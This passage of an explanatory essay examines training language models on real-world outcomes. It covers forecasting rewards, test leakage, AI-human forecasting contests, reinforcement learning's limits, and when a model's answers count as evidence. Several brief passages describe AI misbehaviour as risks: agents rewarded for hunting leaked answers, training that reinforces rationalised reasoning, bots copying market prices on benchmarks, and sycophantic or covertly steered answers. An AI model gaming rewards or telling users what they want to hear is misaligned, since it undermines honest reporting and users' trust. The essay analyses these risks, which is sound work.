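A single outcome is a poor guide to whether a forecast was sensible. In the railway example, the mistaken forecast of 80% scores better than the accurate 55% whenever a line opens on schedule, which happens more than half the time. The accurate forecast's average lead reaches twice the typical effect of chance only after about 60 lines.

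*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), an Oxford thesis, measured how much this noise hinders learning. Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained a small model on them in three ways. The first rewarded the model for being close to the correct answer. The second treated the answer as a probability, so that an answer of 30 had a 30% chance of counting as 100 and otherwise counted as 0. The third rewarded only the correct format. After 512 problems, the model solved about 75% of problems with the first method, 65% with the second and 67.5% with the third. In most runs, the model did worse with noisy feedback than with no feedback on accuracy.

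Levy trained models on real events with known results, and they learned to answer 50% to every question, which guarantees a score of 0.25. In a note added in October 2026, he regrets using GRPO's division by the spread of rewards and says it weakens these results. Turtel's team dropped the division, and their models did learn from outcomes alone, though with far more questions than Levy used in his mathematics experiment. Noise therefore makes training on outcomes slow and expensive, but not impossible.

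Levy had more success using Polymarket prices as the target instead of outcomes. A price of 30 cents directly gives the model a target probability of 30%, while a single outcome depends partly on luck. But prices reflect traders' opinions, so if most traders share a mistake, a model trained on their prices will learn it, just as it would from text. Outcomes are a noisier target, but only they can correct that mistake.

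A lucky result can also reward bad reasoning. Afifi and colleagues show their trained agent forecasting whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026. The agent found mostly old material and reasoned as if the 2024 election had not yet happened. It answered 20%, and because the question resolved as "no", the forecast received an excellent score of 0.04. This was a test run, but in training the same reward would have reinforced the reasoning along with the answer. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding single outcomes can teach models to rationalise what happened.

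### Answers that leak into the test

Past events are a fair test of a forecasting model only if the model has no access to the outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how early reports of near-expert performance in 2024 did not hold up because the tests did not meet this condition. Some tests included events from before the end of the model's training text, so the model could remember the outcomes. In others, the search results contained articles written after the event.

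The choice of questions can also leak outcomes, though less obviously. Suppose researchers collect questions in March that have already been resolved, and one of them asks whether a minister will resign before December. It can only have been resolved this early if the minister resigned. Turtel's team avoided this in 2025 by testing only on questions whose original closing date had passed. They also had another model check for headlines that revealed the result, and removed the questions that had them.

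Leaks are a greater danger when an agent searches during training, because the reward would teach it to hunt for leaked answers. Afifi and colleagues blocked betting sites, removed pages and lines dated after the cutoff, and had a small Claude model check whatever was left. In the run about Iran, these filters rejected two pages that the agent tried to read, which helps explain why it relied on old material. Ye and colleagues used a fixed collection of dated news, which is safer than the live web but contains less.

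Live tournaments are the most reliable protection, since nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due.

### AI and human forecasters in 2026

AI systems took the top two places in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, AFP reported in October in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won before. But on August 20, a few weeks before the contest ended, a bot was first and people were second and third, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

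Metaculus also compares ten professional forecasters directly with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the professionals' probability for the actual outcome to the bots' probability for it. The professionals therefore typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did in the second quarter of 2025, and about 0.3% more in summer 2026.

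A gap that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), so the result doesn't show which team was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Researchers disagree more about ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the best systems may be copying market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it too has an interest in the answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the benchmark's market questions, where forecasters can see the current market price. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, he found that none, including the superforecasters, had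 demonstrably beaten that price.

Afifi and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own agents. When they revealed the market price, every model scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189. When they hid it, each model's score worsened by several times the amount training had improved it. A good score on market questions can therefore come from traders' judgement as much as from the model's.

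These contests don't isolate the effect of outcome training, because the bots differ in their underlying models, search tools and ways of combining forecasts, and general models improved greatly over the same period. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that the leading forecasters are usually specialised systems that start-ups build around general models. Mantic wrote in March that, to its knowledge, the most successful tournament systems used models that had not been trained specifically for forecasting. Its own system beat most professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup without any such training.

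## What feedback from the world can and cannot correct

The forecasting experiments mostly tested models on the kind of question they had trained on, and every question had a recorded answer. More conditions must hold for outcome training to correct the views a model inherits from text. The model has to produce the better answer at least occasionally, because training can only reward what the model produces. Events also have to settle the question, which never happens for some of the questions that divide people most. Finally, what the model learns from the outcomes of tariffs and elections has to change its answers on other subjects.

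### One try or many

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to give answers it could already produce. They study this mainly with mathematics problems, because a program can check the answers. A model's one-try score is the share of problems it solves in a single attempt. Its 64-try score is the share it solves at least once in 64 attempts, which gives some idea of what the model can produce at all. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

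1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

so a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 47% chance over 64 attempts.

Training can raise the one-try score and lower the 64-try score at the same time. Suppose a test has only two problems.

| | Easier problem, per attempt | Harder problem, per attempt | One-try score | 64-try score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 74% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

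The model now solves the easier problem much more reliably, but it no longer solves the harder one, which it used to solve occasionally. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports this pattern for Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning raised the one-try score by 2.1 percentage points, while the 64-try score fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 primary-school problems that a small base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When the base model tried each problem 64 times, drawing its tokens at random, it solved all 29 at least once, and on average 23.5% of its attempts were right. Training therefore made the model dependable on problems it already often solved by chance.

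In another small model, much of the improvement was in presentation. Du and colleagues gave full credit only if the model put the right answer inside the required markers. Training raised that score from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share of right answers in any format rose much less. The untrained model scored 19.2% when they artificially strengthened the internal features that training had amplified, which mostly had to do with arithmetic symbols, line breaks and new steps. But 2,000 further training steps raised the share of right answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the model's mathematics.

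### Problems a model never solves

Training selects among answers the model can already produce because it compares each attempt with its group's average. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all eight 99% of the time.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new ways of reasoning give the model no feedback. It argues that a curriculum, which controls which problems a model trains on as it learns, can extend what the model can solve. A model that has learned to solve moderately hard problems may then occasionally solve a harder one, and training can reward that success.

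This difficulty affects forecasting less because nearly every forecast earns a partial score. If a model's forecasts for new railway lines range from 70% to 90% and the true frequency is 55%, the 70% forecasts will score best on average, so training reinforces them. The model then starts to produce some forecasts of 65%, which score better still, and its forecasts keep moving towards 55% even though none of its first attempts was close to that figure.

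### Rewarding the right answer and sharpening the likely one

If reinforcement learning only made a model's favourite answers more dominant, it would do no more than the hidden majority vote described earlier, and would strengthen shared errors. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared the two processes directly. Sharpening raises every answer's probability to some power and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Training with a reward r for each answer instead moves the probabilities toward

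P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × e^(r/β)

where β sets how strongly the developer penalises departures from the original model. Suppose a common misconception makes a wrong answer the most likely one. The table uses the fourth power for sharpening, and for rewards it uses a β of 0.5 with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others.

| Answer | Before | After sharpening | After training with rewards |
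|---|---|---|---|
| Common wrong answer | 60% | 94.0% | 20.6% |
| Right answer | 30% | 5.9% | 76.0% |
| Another wrong answer | 10% | 0.1% | 3.4% |

Sharpening reduces the right answer's probability to almost zero, while the reward makes it the most likely answer. But the reward, like a prompt, can't raise the probability of an answer that starts at zero.

Mittal and colleagues trained two versions with the same method and changed only the reward. One version was rewarded for correct answers, and the other for answers that were likely under the original model (sharpening). On 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B reached 66.8% with rewards for correctness and 63.5% with sharpening stopped early. When sharpening continued, accuracy fell to 19.6%, largely because the most probable texts are very short. The advantage of rewarding correctness was clearest on harder problems. These scores measure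 success on a single attempt, so they don't rule out that the original model would have solved the same problems in many attempts.

### Training before worked examples

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, suspected that the order of training explains why many studies find only selection. Developers usually show a model worked examples before reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch, saved copies during training, and applied reinforcement learning to the copies, with and without showing them worked examples first.

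Without worked examples, reinforcement learning raised both the one-try and the 32-try scores on primary-school problems. When the model was trained on worked examples first, reinforcement learning raised the one-try score but lowered the 32-try score. The researchers conclude that imitating one given solution to each problem narrows the range of solutions a model will attempt, and that this narrowing is mistakenly attributed to reinforcement learning. If they are right, the narrowing found in other studies comes partly from the usual practice of training on worked examples first, and is not a fixed limit of learning from rewards.

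The benefit still depended on the text the model had read. On competition problems, applying reinforcement learning directly worked less well. Training on another 10 billion tokens of text, much of it mathematical, considerably increased the gain from reinforcement learning, whereas making the model four times as large did not. The results for the earliest copies leave out runs in which the training failed. The comparison also allowed only 32 attempts, and the base model might have caught up if given a few thousand.

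### A few decisions in a long answer

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find where in a model's answers the improvement from reinforcement learning occurs. They used 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, to compare a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning without first being trained on worked examples. Sharpening the base model's probabilities did not reproduce the gain.

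They then had the base model write each answer and compared its most likely next token with the trained model's at every position. Where the two differed, at about 4% of positions, the software used the trained model's token.

| Who wrote the answer | One-try score | 16-try score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model with about 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4% | 43.3% |
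| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

So the base model could write nearly all of a successful answer but tended to make the wrong choice at a few important points. A single opening word recovered about a third of the gain, probably because the trained model's long, careful answers usually start with that word. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, which suggests that training also reduced useful variety in the model's answers.

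Scores over so many attempts can overstate a model's ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 256 times would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once. A model that gets the right number once in hundreds of attempts may have used bad reasoning, in which case it couldn't really solve the problem.

The work of Zhang and colleagues also suggests that the two sides of this debate are partly describing the same thing. Suppose a proof depends on 200 decisions. A base model that makes each one correctly 90% of the time will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises that figure to 99%, the model will succeed about 13% of the time. The training has only selected for decisions the base model already usually made, but the finished proof is effectively new, because the base model would almost never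 produce it in a practical number of attempts.

### Open problems in mathematics

The models in these studies had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and schoolchildren can solve most of the problems used. The best models of 2026 solve problems that no person had solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes dozens of open problems that were solved within a few months, either by AI systems or by people who relied heavily on them. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of internal Claude models.

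The largest single release came from OpenAI in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems in the release, with 63% fully solved and special cases settled for another 27%. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. Of the 372 problems, 42% have a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

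These results show that language models can reach conclusions nobody had already written down. A majority vote among mathematicians would not have produced the proofs, because no mathematician had one. The models more likely found them by combining skills, as described earlier. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a part of the plane where nobody had been able to exclude them, and describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, the kind of result most easily found by trying many candidates, so the results were not mainly lucky finds from a wide search.

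But these mathematics results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal frontier model and puts the average computing used at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but does not describe the model's training. The model's skill could come from better pre-training text, a larger network, reinforcement learning or more computing time per problem. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most results came from one prompt to a single agent. That doesn't show how many times OpenAI tried each problem, which is needed to compare one try with many.

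Earlier statements by OpenAI give this some support but don't settle it. In Scientific American, two researchers behind the company's 2025 olympiad model said that its training included reinforcement learning and that they had also greatly extended the time it could think before answering. When a later model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, OpenAI reported that it was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. Measuring what reinforcement learning added would require giving the corresponding base model the same problems and the same amount of computing.

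Mathematics is also unusually well suited to learning from rewards. The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of what mathematicians expected, and there is no need to wait months for an event. A model that proves theorems may therefore still share its sources' mistakes about economics or history.

Limited reach probably isn't the main obstacle on political questions, because the training text contains both sides of most disputes and a model can already produce either answer. Selection would be enough to correct a mistake if something rewarded the right answer. Reach matters most when the right answer is absent from the text, as relativity is from nineteenth-century physics.

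### Relativity from a model that stops at 1900

One way to test this is with a model trained only on writing from before 1900, which its builders know contains no theory of relativity. GPT-1900, the period model that competed with TypewriterLM earlier, has versions built for physics. Its developer, mhla, describes one of them in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. It has 3.29 billion parameters and started from a base model trained only on pre-1900 text, because the standard version had seen some later material. The developer then trained it for five passes on physics texts from the period, filtered for anachronisms. The next two planned stages were training on example answers and then "discovery RL", which is reinforcement learning aimed at discovery.

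The developer's page describes this intermediate version but does not define the reward in the last stage or list any discoveries. What a discovery would mean depends heavily on how that reward works. Suppose the model proposes explanations for puzzling measurements and a present-day language model scores them. The judge's training data covers relativity, so it can give a higher score to whichever proposal is slightly closer to the theory. Each time it picks the best of eight proposals, it passes on up to three bits of information (2³ = 8). Over 10,000 questions, that adds up to as much as 30,000 bits, or about 600 words of plain text, enough for a short summary of the theory. Such feedback would transfer Einstein's answer from the judge to the model.

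A reward based on measurements would be a fairer test. Newton's physics, if light is treated as particles, predicts that the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight by 0.87 seconds of arc. General relativity predicts 1.75. The scoring program would need only the observed angle, and it would give the model more reward for a closer prediction. But a model could also learn to double the Newtonian estimate without knowing why. To favour the theory over a collection of such corrections, the researchers would need many kinds of measurement, including some held back from training.

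Later ideas can also reach a model through its example answers. Modern models wrote those answers for the version that Luo and colleagues tested. If they also wrote them for the physics version, modern ideas could have reached it before reinforcement learning began. A correct statement about relativity from the finished model would be impressive only if neither the examples nor the judge had supplied it.

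### Taking a political question apart

Events supply only part of the answer to many disputed questions. Someone who answers "Should the minimum wage rise?", for example, has to combine forecasts, claims about causes and judgements of value.

Forecasts are the easy part to correct because we eventually learn whether they were right. For example, we will find out whether parliament approves an increase by June, or whether restaurants in a certain city employ more people next year than this year. Outcome training can therefore reward accurate forecasts on these questions, just as it did for tariffs.

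Someone deciding whether to raise the minimum wage needs to know how many jobs there would be with the increase and how many without it. Only one of those numbers can ever be observed for a given place and year. An accurate forecaster can still get this comparison badly wrong. Suppose that an increase always reduces job growth by two percentage points, and that governments raise the minimum wage only where the economy is doing well.

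| | Job growth without an increase | Effect of the increase | Job growth that people observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions that raise the minimum wage | 3% | −2 points | 1% |
| Regions that leave it alone | 0% | none | 0% |

A model trained on these outcomes will learn to forecast job growth of 1% for the first group and 0% for the second, and its forecasts will be perfect. If someone then asks what would happen if one of the slow-growing regions raised its minimum wage, the model may well predict that job growth would rise to 1%, when in fact the region would lose 2% of its jobs. More outcomes of the same kind would make the model more confident in this wrong answer, just as more text that shares an error makes it more confident in that error.

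A good comparison can fix this. If a lottery decided which regions raised their minimum wage, the two groups of regions would be alike on average, and the difference between them would measure the effect. Vivalt's economics forecasts, described earlier, were mostly about experiments of this kind, and a developer could use such results as rewards. But governments rarely set minimum wages by lottery, so economists have to look for regions that resemble each other in other ways and use professional judgement to decide whether they are similar enough. A reward based on such a study would therefore depend partly on economists' assumptions, and would pass on any mistake that most of them share.

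Suppose all of this went well, and everyone agreed that an increase would give 100,000 workers another £1,000 a year each and put 2,000 people out of work. The workers would gain £100 million in total, or £50,000 for each job lost. Someone who thinks that losing a job is as bad as other workers missing out on £30,000 will support the increase, while someone who puts the figure at £70,000 will oppose it. Research on what usually happens to people who lose their jobs may change their minds, but no later event will show that either figure was correct.

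A developer could turn the dispute into a question with a checkable answer by asking the model to predict what share of voters will support the increase. A model trained to predict this well would learn how voters weigh jobs against pay, but not how they should weigh them. If it gave the majority's view as its own judgement, it would be accurately reproducing a population's opinions.

Outcome training therefore leaves a model's values as earlier training set them, unless it changes them as a side effect. A model could forecast jobs and pay very well and still recommend whatever its pre-training text, raters or developers favoured.

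### Answers that take decades

Some factual questions resolve too late to be useful. A school reform's effect on pupils' earnings, for example, may take twenty years to appear. Developers can't simply use old reforms instead, because the model must not already know how they turned out. A model trained to forecast 2026 results from the standpoint of 2006 could have read only text written up to 2006, which would rule out every leading model today.

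Period models such as talkie could help, because nearly a century of history has followed the end of talkie's training text. A developer could have talkie forecast the events of the 1930s and 1940s and reward it for accuracy. But the leaks described earlier would be a serious problem, because training would reward talkie for using any leaked information about later events. Any skill it gained would also come from a world very different from today's.

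Long-range forecasts are also less independent of one another than they seem. A thousand twenty-year forecasts that end in 2026 all cover the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. A model whose forecasts happened to be pessimistic would score well on hundreds of them for that one reason. The thousand results may therefore carry no more information than a few dozen independent ones, and adding more questions about the same two decades would help little.

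### Who chooses the questions

Even among questions that resolve quickly, somebody has to choose which to ask. The training sets described in the previous section came from betting sites and news articles, and the researchers kept questions with clear answers. Such sets will contain a lot about elections, court cases and what politicians say in public, and much less about matters that journalists ignore or that nobody measures.

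An uneven choice of training questions can give a model a lean it didn't have before, even if every answer it learns is correct. Suppose public debate exaggerates both effects of a minimum wage increase, and a model has learned from it that the increase would eliminate 4,000 jobs instead of 2,000 and raise pay by £200 million instead of £100 million. The exaggerations cancel out, because the gain in pay is still £50,000 for each job lost. Then a developer trains the model on hundreds of questions about employment and none about pay. The table shows the result for a user who counts each lost job as equal to £70,000 of other workers' pay.

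| What the model expects | Jobs lost, valued at £70,000 each | Gain in pay | Verdict for this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | £140 million | £100 million | Against |
| Before outcome training | £280 million | £200 million | Against |
| After training on employment only | £140 million | £200 million | In favour |

The training made the model more accurate but its advice worse, without anyone having to falsify an outcome or reward a political opinion. A careful developer would ask about both costs and benefits, but would still have to decide which effects to count as costs and which as benefits, and people on different sides of the dispute would choose differently.

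### Whether accuracy changes a model's politics

Most questions people ask a chatbot will never appear in a training set of resolved events, so the value of outcome training for contested matters depends on how far its effects spread to other questions. The closest evidence on politics comes from an experiment that used factual data instead of outcomes. *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes how Suyash Fulay of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues tested reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during post-training.

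The researchers first had three open reward models, trained on people's preferences, score more than 13,000 political statements generated by GPT-3.5. The models scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. The researchers suspected that the people who rated the answers had passed on their own opinions. To test this, they trained other reward models on three collections of factual and scientific statements that researchers commonly use as a standard of truthfulness, after removing the small amount of explicitly political content they found. The models trained on each collection also scored left-leaning statements higher.

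One reading is that no dataset is completely objective, so even carefully checked facts can carry a political slant. The other is that the underlying language models already associated truth with certain political positions, and that training them to recognise truth strengthened the association. The second reading fits somewhat better, because the lean was similar for all three datasets, and a slant in the data would probably differ between them. But the datasets could share a slant, since the researchers who compile them may have similar habits.

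The political statements could also be responsible. If GPT-3.5 wrote more accurate or more polished statements for the left than for the right, a reward model might score them higher for that reason alone. A stronger test would compare left-leaning and right-leaning statements that experts had matched for accuracy, and would also include pure value statements, which can't be true or false in the same way.

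The experiment shows that training on facts doesn't automatically remove a political lean. It is weaker evidence about training on real-world outcomes, because people decided which statements in the collections were true. A model could keep a lean that matches the sources of a fact collection when trained on that collection, but the lean could still lead it to mispredict election results or employment figures.

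OpenForecaster's improved calibration carried over to science and general knowledge, so a model that learns to be less sure of its forecasts may also become less sure of other claims. That would make its political answers milder without changing their direction. For example, a model that moved from 95% to 75% confidence that an increase in the minimum wage costs no jobs would hedge more but still lean the same way. On the other hand, Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1's views on many subjects by training it on a few hundred answers about economics, so narrow training can affect a model's politics. However, their training text expressed a consistent outlook, unlike a list of resolved events.

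Studies of mathematics training suggest that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model unchanged. Bansal and colleagues found that it hardly changed scores on six general tests unrelated to mathematics, while training on worked examples lowered them by four to eight points on average. Du and colleagues found that the changes inside their model were small and concentrated near its output. These results suggest that reinforcement learning on one subject may preserve a model's other abilities but also leave mistaken beliefs about other subjects uncorrected. Neither study tested opinions, but feedback on equations is unlikely to correct a model's view of the minimum wage.

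The forecasting studies report accuracy and calibration, which don't show whether a model's politics changed. Testing that directly would take fairly few resources. Researchers could train one copy of a model on real outcomes and a second copy on the same questions with the outcomes shuffled, so that both copies saw the same subjects and the same proportion of "yes" results. They would then ask both copies and the original model the same political questions, with separate questions about forecasts, causes and values. If only the first copy changed its estimate of how many jobs would be lost to a minimum wage increase, the outcomes would have corrected a belief. If it also changed its view of how much a lost job matters, something other than the evidence would have caused that change, because none of the outcomes bore on that question.

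## When a model's judgement counts as evidence

Outcome training covers only some of the questions people ask. Few users know how their chatbot was trained, but they still have to decide how much weight to give its answers. The argument against trusting models relies on a reasonable test: an answer supports a claim to the extent that the model is more likely to give it if the claim is true than if it is false.

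### What one answer is worth

The listener multiplies the odds on the claim by a likelihood ratio, as in the earlier calculation about prompts. Here the ratio is the chance of a yes if the claim is true divided by the chance of a yes if it is false.

Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then asks one of three models about it.

| | Says yes if the claim is true | Says yes if it is false | Belief after a yes | Belief after a no |
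|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Model B | 85% | 20% | 81% | 16% |
| Model told to say yes | 100% | 100% | 50% | – |

Model A accepts more true claims than model B, but its yes is much weaker evidence because it also accepts most false ones. A no from model A lowers confidence in a claim by 30 percentage points, while a yes raises it by only 10. An answer that goes against a model's known lean is generally stronger evidence than one that follows it. The exception is a model that adapts to its user, because its answer may go against its usual lean only to agree with the person asking.

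The two rates depend on the kind of question. The same model might perform like model B on chemistry and like model A on disputes where most of its training text takes one side, so a good record in chemistry is weak evidence that its answers on tariffs are reliable.

### When several models agree

If three models like A all answer yes, and their mistakes are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. That raises belief from 50% to 77%. But if all three answers come from one source, belief should rise only to 60%, because the second and third answers add no evidence.

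In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) examined how a novice should judge experts who disagree, and proved a more general version of this. He imagines a guru whose followers repeat his opinions. A follower's agreement adds no evidence if the follower is equally likely to echo the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, even if the follower echoes only 40% of the guru's opinions. To add evidence, a second source needs some way to catch the first one's mistakes, such as running a separate experiment or critically checking the first source's reasons.

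*When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower who chose the guru carefully may be an exception to the principle, because that choice is some evidence that the guru is reliable, even though the follower's later opinions are copies. Similarly, a developer who trains a model on an encyclopedia because its articles have proved accurate might add evidence that the encyclopedia is reliable.

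Several studies suggest that different models' mistakes overlap more than one would hope, though not completely. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one would be expected if their mistakes were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

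*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. However, the human figures come from earlier research, and a set of questions with many surprising outcomes would raise the correlation for any group of forecasters.

Using models from different companies is an obvious remedy, but it helps surprisingly little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same true and false statements. If two models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept a given false statement is

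p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

One of their methods used the models' internal activity to judge statements. With this method, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. The table applies those figures to two models like B that both answer yes, assuming the same correlation holds for true claims.

| Second model | Belief after both say yes |
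|---|---|
| Exact copy of the first | 81% |
| Same family (correlation 0.36) | 89% |
| Different family (correlation 0.26) | 90% |
| Independent | 95% |

The actual rates of shared error showed much the same pattern. Pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements, and pairs from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so for a user who wants a second opinion, the second model's accuracy matters more than who made it. Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to over 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

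### The argument from origins

A sceptic may say that a model's training data made it give its answer, so it would have given the same answer whatever the truth was. People say similar things about each other, such as "you only believe that because of how you were raised". Philosophers call this a debunking argument.

*Irrelevant Influences* (Katia Vavova, 2016) discusses the case of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements whose truth depends on facts, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, because having gone to Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound.

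But a belief's cause can also be a good reason for it. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that the baby is called Owen. The memory both explains the belief and supports it. Similarly, a model answers that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen because it was trained on text containing that claim, and people wrote that text because of chemists' experiments. If the experiments had come out differently, the text and the model's answer would probably have been different too.

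Human beliefs have causes too, so if having a cause were enough to undermine a belief, all of them would be undermined. Vavova therefore looks for a way to tell harmful influences from harmless ones. She imagines an experiment in which people watch a video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill patients. Afterwards they learn that hidden images in the video had primed half of them to interpret the data in a particular way. A participant can't reasonably conclude that she was in the unprimed half because she found the data convincing. The experimenter might have been primed too, as anyone might, but has no particular reason to think so.

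Vavova concludes that people should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good reason to think they are mistaken. That reason must be independent of the belief and the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter demand that people first prove they are reliable. Nobody could prove that without relying on some belief already in doubt, so the demand would leave people with almost nothing to believe.

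The principle gives different results for language models depending on the subject. Chinese and Western models can favour opposite sides in the same border incident, and changing the language of the prompt can change a model's answer. As with Cohen's two universities, the models disagree for reasons unrelated to who was at fault. That is a good independent reason to distrust their verdicts on such incidents, but no comparable evidence suggests that they are wrong about water.

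In Vavova's account, White holds that such worries are really about disagreement. She replies that a dictator could indoctrinate everyone in the same way, so that nobody disagreed, and the beliefs would still be suspect. Language models share many of their errors, so if every chatbot takes the same side, their agreement doesn't show that their training text was sound. Yarandi (2023) argues in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* that learning where a belief came from can sometimes be a reason to look into the matter again without being a reason to give the belief up.

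The sceptic can still point out that people learn from experience as well as from teaching. A farmer who was taught a false theory of soil will see the crops fail, while a base model only receives text. Goldman describes a listener who believes a stranger naming the make and colour of passing cars, until he sees that the stranger is blindfolded. A language model seems to be in the stranger's position.

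A model can still be a good source on things it has not observed, because its training text contains many reports from people who looked, measured or experimented. It is a much worse source where most writers only repeated one another. Models that search for documents, run calculations or train on outcomes also have some independent contact with the world. People, too, rely on others for most of what they know about distant countries, other centuries and the effects of a tariff on an economy. The origin of a model's views in its training text is therefore a strong reason to distrust them where writers would have written much the same whatever the truth was, as with the moral assumptions of 1930, but a weak one where their reports depended on the facts.

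### The argument from steerability

A second argument is that if someone can steer a model to say anything, its answers are not evidence. This is true of answers the model was instructed to give. A model told to defend a claim will do so whether or not the claim is true, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

An unsteered answer has its own two rates, and the fact that other prompts would have produced other answers doesn't change them. The same is true of a barrister's private advice, even though the barrister can argue either side.

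Steerability undermines trust in a model's answers when people can't tell whether the model has been steered. Companies that build products on a chatbot can add instructions that users don't see, and retraining leaves no trace in the conversation. Suppose a hidden instruction to say yes produces one in five answers from a model like B. The model will then answer yes to 88% of true claims and 36% of false ones, so a yes will raise belief in a claim to 71% instead of 81%. A no is still as strong as evidence as it was before, because only unsteered answers can be no.

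A user can therefore ask who was in a position to steer the answer and what they would have wanted. Goldman recommends asking the same about human experts. He cites research on studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. By the same reasoning, a shop's chatbot provides little evidence that a mattress is good when it recommends the shop's own, but strong evidence when it recommends a competitor's.

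Steering also matters less when a model supplies an argument that the reader can check. If a computer has verified every step of a proof, the proof is valid whether or not somebody ordered the model to prove the theorem. Goldman calls the reader's justification in such cases direct, since it rests on the premises and how well they support the conclusion, not on the speaker.

Few political arguments can be checked in this way, because readers can't verify all the premises and may not notice what is missing. Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* describes a friend of the writer who wished that people would accept the conclusions of valid arguments. The writer decided that this would be a terrible idea, because he could out-argue most uneducated people. A reader who can't find the flaw in a clever argument learns little from that if the arguer could have defended the opposite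 view just as well.

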